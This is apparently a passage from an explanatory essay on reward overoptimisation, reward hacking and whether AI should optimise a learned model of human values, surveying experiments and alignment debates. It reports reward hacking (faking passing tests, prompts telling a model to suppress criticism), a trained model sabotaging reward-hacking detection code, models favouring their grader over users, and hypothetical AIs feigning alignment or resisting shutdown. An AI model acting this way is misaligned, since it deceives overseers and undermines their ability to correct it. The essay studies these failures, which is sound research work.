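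| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing with dropout. Finding that peak requires a gold judge, and the one used here, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who cannot check quality often enough to know when to stop.

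Dropping too many criteria removes useful information. At a 60% dropout rate, the late medical score was half a point lower than with the full rubric. Dropout is also less effective when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear structure, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers' alternative, Block Dropout, groups similar criteria and drops them together. It raised the gold score further for both subjects and all three model sizes.

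Dropout randomly removes criteria from a rubric and cannot add missing ones. Both judges graded against rubrics, so these results don't show whether dropout helps with qualities that a rubric leaves out.

### Fresh human labels

Developers can also update the proxy by having people rate the policy's latest answers. These ratings can expose an error, but the proxy must be flexible enough to learn from them. In the earlier example of answer length, a straight line fitted to three short answers led the policy to write worthless answers of 1,000 words. If raters score one of these and the developers refit the line, it slopes downwards, and the next policy will write answers that are as short as possible. A quadratic curve fitted to the same four answers would correctly peak at 500 words.

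New labels also don't correct mistakes that raters keep making. The labellers who preferred GPT-2's copied summaries would probably have kept rewarding copying in later rounds. New user ratings also did not stop GPT-4o from becoming more flattering.

### How combining rewards can cause drift

Because every reward leaves something out, developers often add several together. Li, Woo and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this can ruin performance on the main task even when each reward is reasonable. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The models learned to give only a guess, which always earned the reward for brevity.

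Their explanation is that brevity is much easier to achieve. Suppose each reward is worth half a point, and a policy can either guess briefly or try to solve the problem. In their simplified model, η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, whichever approach the policy takes. When a serious attempt does not earn both, it is still correct with probability ρ. The advantage of guessing is

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × 0.5.

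If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, guessing earns 0.315 points more on average. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that training in this model converges on guessing from any starting point if η and ρ are below 1. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for earning one than for earning neither.

Giving brevity less weight does not reliably help. Suppose a policy makes eight wrong attempts at a hard problem, and two of them are short. If brevity is worth 0.1 points, the short answers score 0.1 and the others score 0. If training divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, as it did for SciJudge, each short answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if brevity were worth a full point.

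The researchers' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. In their experiments, the reward was

correctness × (1 + brevity) / 2,

where both quantities are 0 or 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy is the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

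| Reward | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 |

The method decides which reward should come first by briefly training a separate policy on each one and choosing the reward whose policy moves least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. It chose correctness in every test, but the researchers note that a small shift does not guarantee a good objective. The method also assumes that one reward deserves priority. A program could check correctness in these experiments, but a developer training a model to write stories or propose research may have only several imperfect judgements.

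Li, Woo and colleagues also tried Rubric Dropout on three combined rewards: correctness, brevity and a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers. The policy still exploited the two easier rewards, and its accuracy fell severely. Dropping rewards at random doesn't make the remaining ones equally hard to earn.

### Making exploits readable

Reinforcement learning stores what a policy learns in billions of parameters. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested an alternative that stores it in words. One language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to earn a higher score, as in the contract-review system described earlier. The contract-review system's trick of opening with stock legal terms was visible in its prompt.

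In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, the model had to link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, and list reasons why each pair might be invalid. Because an LLM judge read the whole reply, honest criticism could lower the score. Optimised prompts often included instructions to avoid criticism or to present every link as valid.

Biddulph and Carroll compared these prompts with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the reasoning did. They then told a language model which hack to remove and had it delete the instructions that described it. The proxy score fell, but the true reward rose and hacking became less common.

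Prompt optimisation did not fully match the performance of reinforcement learning on two of the three tasks, although reinforcement learning used roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls. A developer could still use prompt optimisation to find flaws in a reward, then fix them before training with reinforcement learning.

The method may miss some exploits. If a model already hacks without being instructed to, the optimised prompt need not mention the hack. In rare cases, a prompt encouraged hacking without describing it. Most of the experiments also asked the optimiser to look for hacks, because the models seemed to avoid suggesting them otherwise. All the hacks were simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so the method's advantage over monitoring that reasoning may be smaller for complex exploits.

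### What each method needs to know

These methods require different kinds of knowledge about the true objective.

| Method | What a developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | How far the policy can move before quality falls |
| Quantiliser | That serious harm is rare in the base distribution |
| Ensemble | That the reward models make different mistakes |
| Adversarial training and RubricArmor | How to recognise a bad answer that scores well |
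| Rubric Dropout | That the full rubric covers what matters |
| Fresh human labels | That people can judge the policy's latest answers |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | Which reward should take priority |
| Prompt optimisation | Which strategies are unacceptable |

A quantiliser requires no judgement of individual outputs, but its guarantee weakens as selection becomes stricter. Adversarial training can address specific exploits if someone or something can recognise them. Exploits are hard to recognise in research proposals, where an invented result may look like a real one. An instruction in an optimised prompt to invent results is much easier to recognise, which is a reason to look for exploits there even if the final policy will be trained by reinforcement learning.

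## Should an AI aim at a learned model of human values?

Quantilisers, ensembles and repaired rubrics are all designed for a score that is wrong somewhere. A more ambitious plan is to have an AI learn what people value and pursue that directly. Language models have already learned a great deal about human value judgements from text, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Part of the dispute is about motivation, since a model can predict what people value without acting on it. The rest is about search, because a value model that is right about ordinary situations may be badly wrong about the plans a powerful system finds when it looks for high ratings.

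### Values as a natural abstraction

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes an optimistic case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth first imagines a perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people. It predicts everything they will say and choose, so it must contain their values. But nobody could give those values to an AI as a goal without first working out which patterns of molecules correspond to them. A molecular simulation of a forest has the same problem, because it contains trees but has no variable for "tree".

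Neural networks that learn by prediction often represent concepts in a convenient form. Researchers have found networks in which one neuron, or a simple direction in the network's internal activity, responds to trees, although nobody programmed it to. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that matters far away from it. The exact position of each cell in a leaf makes no detectable difference a kilometre away, but the tree's species helps to predict what other trees are like. A system that cannot keep track of every molecule should therefore learn to use such summaries.

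"Human" is probably a natural abstraction too, and Wentworth expects values to be part of the information it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. In the essay, Wentworth gives a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth has since narrowed the claim, and is now at least 85% confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but thinks the values themselves may not be. A model could share the human concepts of friendship and honesty without a simple representation of how people weigh one against the other. BERT's moral direction, which handled obvious cases but made large errors on others, fits this weaker claim.

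### Why more feedback could make things worse

Even if a model has a simple representation of human values, further training has to turn that representation into the model's goal. In Wentworth's scenario, developers take a model that has learned to predict the world and train it on feedback about what people want. The feedback is only a proxy for what people want, because raters make mistakes. The model can fit it by using the concept of human values it already has, or by learning how the raters behave, including their mistakes. The hope is that the model will use its existing concept because that is easier, even though the concept only approximates the feedback.

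A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is delicate. Suppose training favours whichever explanation gives the shortest description of itself and the data together. Describing "human values" takes only 10 bits, because the model already has the concept, while a detailed model of the raters takes 200. If the raters' consistent mistakes let the detailed model save 0.01 bits per comparison, it becomes the better explanation after 190 / 0.01 = 19,000 comparisons. If their mistakes are more regular and it saves 0.1 bits per comparison, that happens after 1,900 comparisons. For training to settle on human values, the data must be good enough to point to them but too noisy or too scarce to reveal how the raters work. Wentworth accepts that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

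*Alignment By Default* gives this step a 10–20% chance of success if the simple representation exists, and the whole path about 10%. Wentworth considers trial and error the most likely source of failure. Developers would try many training objectives and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, which would also favour AIs that are good at appearing to behave well. The scenario includes no way to detect deception, so nobody could be sure the approach had worked. If it had, the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, and people could ask it to design its successors with less fear that small errors would grow with each generation.

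Some readers were more pessimistic and argued from the same premises that a model which already represents what its trainers want can easily imitate an aligned model while pursuing something else. Another reader preferred helpfulness to people as the target. Any good predictor may learn that concept too, and it would remain useful if human values changed.

### Barnett on GPT-4 and older fears

Wentworth wrote before chatbots could discuss ethics fluently. By 2023 GPT-4 could, and it generally did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change some minds at MIRI, whose researchers had long illustrated the danger of AI with wishes that go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, imagined someone wishing for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a genie granting the wish by throwing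 her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

Barnett argues that value specification is easier than MIRI had suggested. Specifying values means having an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that understands human values does not necessarily provide this, because it could lie about them or stay silent. But people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett does not claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, and leaves open whether developers can make an AI care about the answers.

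Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and a predictive model of those values does not put it there. One participant in the discussion summarised Barnett's side by saying that a program can now refer to human values with a very short instruction, "ask GPT what's good". A critic answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others defended Barnett on the grounds that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning.

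Soares raised the more practical objection that knowing someone should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is easier than finding concepts that remain good when a system optimises for them strongly. Barnett considers human-level judgement a fair standard, and reads Yudkowsky's early essays as setting no higher one. But the experiments with LLM judges support Soares, because policies learned to exploit even a judge that graded nearly all ordinary answers correctly. GPT-4's sensible answers are good evidence that people can now consult a value function about ordinary cases, but weak evidence that it would be safe to give one to a maximiser.

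Yudkowsky would not want a superintelligence to aim at a learned model of human values. He thinks it should instead have aims such as accepting correction and keeping its impact low, and that a language model cannot learn these from people because people do not have them. A commenter replied that people do write about such aims, so a model can learn what the words mean.

### The fragility of value

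Yudkowsky's best-known reason for wanting such precision is that human value may be fragile, so that losing one component could destroy nearly all of it. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, would produce only the feeling. Yudkowsky does not expect the missing values to reappear on their own, because human boredom is a product of one evolutionary history. Most optimisers would explore only as much as they needed and then repeat whatever worked best.

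*On the fragility of values* distinguishes values that are incomplete from values that are complete but have something added. Let V be everything people value and W some unrelated aim, and suppose an AI maximises V + W. If W can never change the total by more than 1 point, the AI's choice is within 1 point of the best possible V, because any world with a V higher by more than that would have had a higher total. A small addition therefore does little harm. But leaving boredom out of the AI's values amounts to adding a W that cancels the whole value of variety, and that W may be very large.

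A commenter on the essay objected that things can be plentiful without anyone maximising them. The modern economy, for example, produces a great deal of carbon dioxide as a by-product. An AI might similarly preserve variety because it is useful for something else, but would do so only as long as variety stayed useful.

The argument also assumes that people write down the AI's goal once and then hand control to a maximiser. If they can watch the results and revise the goal, leaving out a value may do much less harm. How much less depends on whether they notice the omission in time and whether the AI lets them correct it.

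### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse. An AI that maximises a learned model of human values will tend to favour options that the model overrates, even if the model is unbiased on average. This tendency is strongest where the model is least certain. In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the losing actions about 90% of the time.

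An obvious remedy is to make the AI treat its value model as an estimate and avoid plans it is unsure about. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing three quantities: V is what people really value, T is the formal definition the AI is trying to estimate, and U is its current estimate. Learning more about the world brings U closer to T but does not reduce any gap between T and V.

Suppose developers define an AI's goal, T, as whatever human brains most want, and giving everyone heroin turns out to satisfy T best. At first the AI is unsure about T, so it treats people's behaviour as evidence and stops when they shout "stop". Later it scans a brain in complete detail and becomes certain that this is what T requires. The uncertainty that protected people is then gone, and the AI carries on when they shout because shouting gives it no new evidence about T.

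Uncertainty that can never be resolved would not help either. If nothing counts as evidence about T, shouting doesn't, and the AI again has no reason to stop. An extremely cautious AI might never act at all, and its developers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe. Yudkowsky expects a strong optimiser to find the mistakes in their judgement of which cases are safe.

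Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had worked out exactly when this warning applies. If U and V follow correlated bell curves, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. The failure can also run in only one direction. An AI that maximised smiles might fill space with microscopic smiling faces without creating any happiness, whereas an AI that maximised happiness would also produce more smiles than usual. The later proofs about heavy tails and errors that depend on quality supply some of the missing conditions and show that the curse is not inevitable.

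### Siren worlds

In Stuart Armstrong's 2014 version of the problem, an evil superintelligence designs future worlds for people to inspect. It wants them to choose a terrible world, so it builds one that looks irresistible. The longer people study this siren world, the more they seem to learn about the meaning of goodness. A future world contains far more detail than anyone can inspect, so the superintelligence can hide the suffering where no one will look.

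Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the scenario. The siren world is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection could find it. The search could also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, where nothing is deliberately hidden but everything is directed at making a good impression. Truly good worlds will probably do worse on inspection than marketing worlds, because people in a good world have better things to do than constantly announce how happy they are.

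The danger depends on how the system searches. Suppose one world in a million is acceptable, and one in a trillion is a marketing world that outscores all the others. If the system inspects a billion worlds and takes the highest-scoring one, it has a 0.1% chance of picking a marketing world. If it inspects ten trillion, it almost certainly will. If it stops at the first world that passes, the chance is about one in a million however many worlds there are. Armstrong recommends this kind of restraint, or choosing among a limited set of realistic options. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about real policies give only about 33.6 million possible futures, which are unlikely to include a marketing world unless one of the decisions releases an AI that is itself optimising for approval.

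A learned value model has the same weakness as the inspector if it is given only a description. SciThinker's proposals are a small example, because the judge could not distinguish a successful study from an abstract that described one.

### The pointers problem

Even if no one is trying to fool the evaluator and the AI sincerely wants to learn what people value, Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is still unclear what the AI should learn. Suppose the AI shows someone sets of pictures of different worlds and asks for ratings. A massacre is taking place in one world, but only half of the sets from that world show it, and showing it lowers the rating by 100 points. Preventing the massacre would raise that world's average rating by 50 points, but so would keeping it out of all the pictures, so the ratings give the AI no reason to prefer prevention.

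People want the massacre not to happen, whether or not they would ever hear of it. Wentworth expresses this by modelling a person as choosing the action a that maximises

expected value of u(X), given a.

Here u is the person's utility function and X stands for latent variables, which the person infers but does not observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. The person's behaviour depends only on their estimate of u(X), but they care about u(X) itself. They may care about the happiness of people they will never meet without this ever affecting their choices, in which case an AI could not learn that they care by watching them.

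The latent variables also belong to the person's picture of the world, which may be wrong. Someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, nothing can satisfy that wish. An AI that uses the person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, while an AI that uses a better picture may find nothing in it that matches what the person values. Having people rate the AI's actions instead of the outcomes doesn't avoid this problem, because people may lack the concepts to judge an action, as a medieval farmer would if asked to approve a genetic engineering project.

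*The Pointers Problem* and *Alignment By Default* are more compatible than their titles suggest. If happiness and trees are natural abstractions, an AI's world model should contain something that corresponds to each, though it may contain nothing that corresponds to ghosts. But Wentworth has since stressed that a matching concept only makes a pointer to it possible. Developers still need a training signal that selects the concept itself rather than somebody's opinion of it. Asking GPT-4 whether an outcome is good doesn't provide that signal, because GPT-4 predicts what people would say about a description of the outcome.

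### Turner's objection to maximising a grader

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the assumption behind most of these arguments that the AI should look for plans that some evaluator rates highly. In 2022 Turner illustrated the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. If he cares about her judgement, he has a reason to find out how to fool her, but if he cares about working hard, he doesn't, because a false report of hard work gives him nothing he wants.

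A system that proposes plans in order to get high ratings is in the first boy's position. If it plans well, it searches for the plans the grader will rate highest, including plans the grader overrates. Improving the grader puts it in a contest with the planner, which is part of the same machine. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. Turner would therefore abandon the design instead of trying to perfect the grader.

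The second boy still makes plans and compares them. In Turner's story he walks into school, hears his friends discussing a video game and predicts that he will daydream about it in his mathematics class, so he finds an excuse to leave the conversation. He chooses this without searching every possible plan for the one he would rate highest. He is not looking for ways to deceive himself about what counts as hard work, although someone else could still deceive him.

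Turner also distinguishes the goal of a trained model from the reward that trained it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action. An AI that receives a point whenever it touches a diamond may learn to seek diamonds, to touch things or to do something else, but it won't necessarily seek points. A developer can therefore use a grader during training without building an AI that tries to maximise the grader's output.

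This distinction does not remove the risk of overoptimisation. Best-of-n sampling has no goals, yet it selects outputs that a reward model overrates. Training can also select for high scores even if the trained model never seeks them. The policy that gave every Hacker News post the same headline did not need to reason about its reward model to exploit it. Turner's proposal also leaves open how to make an AI care about hard work rather than the appearance of it. One critic added that some planning against an estimate of reward is unavoidable when an AI has no human behaviour to copy and cannot easily practise.

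### Steiner's objection to true values

Charlie Steiner questions whether there is a single true objective for the AI to miss. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in Steiner's series on Goodhart's law, argues that inferring anyone's values requires choices that no fact about their brain can settle. For example, a smoker might buy a packet every day and say every day that they want to quit. A model of this person could treat the purchases as the real preference and the words as talk, or the words as the real preference and the purchases as lapses. Either model can fit everything the smoker does. Experiments on language models run into a similar difficulty. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities appeared or vanished depending on whether it could answer "No preference".

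Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart, in which people have one exact set of values, the AI's version is slightly different, and strong optimisation turns the difference into a disaster. Steiner replaces this with Relative Goodhart, in which there are only different sets of inferred values to compare with one another. These mostly agree about everyday choices but disagree in strange situations, where Steiner does not think any hidden fact makes one of them correct. On this view, an AI does badly if it pushes the world into those situations, or if it models people in ways they would object to.

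People's wishes about how an AI should interpret them, which Steiner calls meta-preferences, are therefore central to the problem. The smoker may want an AI to give their statements more weight than their purchases. An AI has to infer meta-preferences too, so the method is circular, which Steiner accepts.

Steiner uses these ideas to assess practical proposals. One is to put more resources into supervision. A dolphin rewarded for each piece of litter it brings may learn to tear the litter into smaller pieces, but its trainers can inspect the whole pool before rewarding it. Such supervision works only while people understand what the AI is doing. In one experiment, people trying to train a robot to grasp a ball mistakenly rewarded it for holding its hand between the ball and the camera. Another proposal is to have an AI imitate human reasoning, only faster and for longer. It would inherit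 many human preferences, but Steiner doubts that it would stay recognisably human if developers pushed its abilities far enough.

A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI cannot simply avoid unfamiliar situations, because the future always differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technology. An earlier critic of the series argued that true values may exist even if they are hard to infer, and thought Goodhart's law was, if anything, more worrying if they don't exist. The standard argument assumes that a correct target exists and shows that optimisation can still go wrong.

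### A weaker assumption about value

The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows that warnings about proxies depend little on there being a precise true objective. It reworks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which maximising a score drives everything the score omits to a minimum. Their model guarantees arbitrarily large harm only if true value can fall without limit. Neth considers this requirement implausible, because proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

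Neth replaces this requirement with two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if the best possible world keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. In that case, maximising the proxy can never lead to the best world. Actual Balance holds if the present world contains enough of some omitted feature that any world with the minimum amount of it would be worse. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

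In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources require that

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20.

The best world has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to a world with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Starting from 3 units of each, this lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each, it raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only in the first.

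Minimal Balance requires agreement only about which worlds are best, not about how much better one world is than another. Actual Balance requires an ordering of worlds, which can be incomplete. These requirements address some, but not all, of Steiner's concerns. A person without an exact utility function may still be sure that a world with no beauty would be worse than the present one, but people whose values conflict may not agree even on that.

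Neth thinks these results leave decision theory in a dilemma, because a utility function that covers everything people care about is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to use leaves things out. Barnett's argument suggests a way out, because a language model can judge outcomes using far more of human value than anyone could put in a formula. Neth's theorem is about scores that omit features entirely, so it does not show that such a model would fail. If the model did fail, the cause would have to be errors in how it weighs the features, as in Goodhart's curse.

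Neth also considers what to do about an imperfect proxy. Making an AI's preferences consistent does not help, since a perfectly consistent AI could still kill everyone. Neth is more sympathetic to "chill optimization", in which people pursue a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They would need to know whether true value was rising or falling, though they would not have to measure it. But harm may appear late or have other causes, and an AI may resist being switched off.

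### What reward training has taught models

Wentworth hopes that feedback will lead a model to use its existing concept of human values, while Turner expects reward to shape a model without becoming its goal. Recent experiments bear on both claims. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked.

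The model learned to cheat on the tests, and its behaviour also worsened in unrelated situations. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, though nothing in the reward had favoured sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The researchers' explanation is that human text associates cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so learning to cheat made the model misbehave in other ways too. Feedback did lead the model to draw on a human concept, as Wentworth hoped, but the concept was wrongdoing rather than human values.

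When the model was told in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The rewarded actions were much the same with both prompts, so the reward alone did not determine the model's wider behaviour. This supports Turner's view of training, but relying on that view would be risky because developers would need to know how a model interprets its rewards.

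In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested more directly whether training makes models favour their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

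Reward does not necessarily become a model's goal, but this result suggests that it can move a model in that direction. The result also resembles the period after Wentworth's window, when a model has had enough feedback to learn about the people or programs giving it. The evidence comes from a single run, and the researchers created the conflict by teaching the models what each side wanted. Siding with a grader in such a test does not show that a model pursues reward everywhere. Safety training might also have changed the trend.

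Van der Weij and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a developer divides a million training episodes evenly among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment has up to 10,000 chances to earn a reward, but that falls to 100 if the developer uses 10,000 environments. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn a reward in all million episodes either way.

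Caring about what users want could also earn reward across many environments, as long as the graders favour it. It earns less than caring about the grader's verdict only where that verdict differs from what users want. Højmark and colleagues' results are compatible with this account but do not test it, because comparing stages of one run cannot separate the effect of varied training from that of more training.
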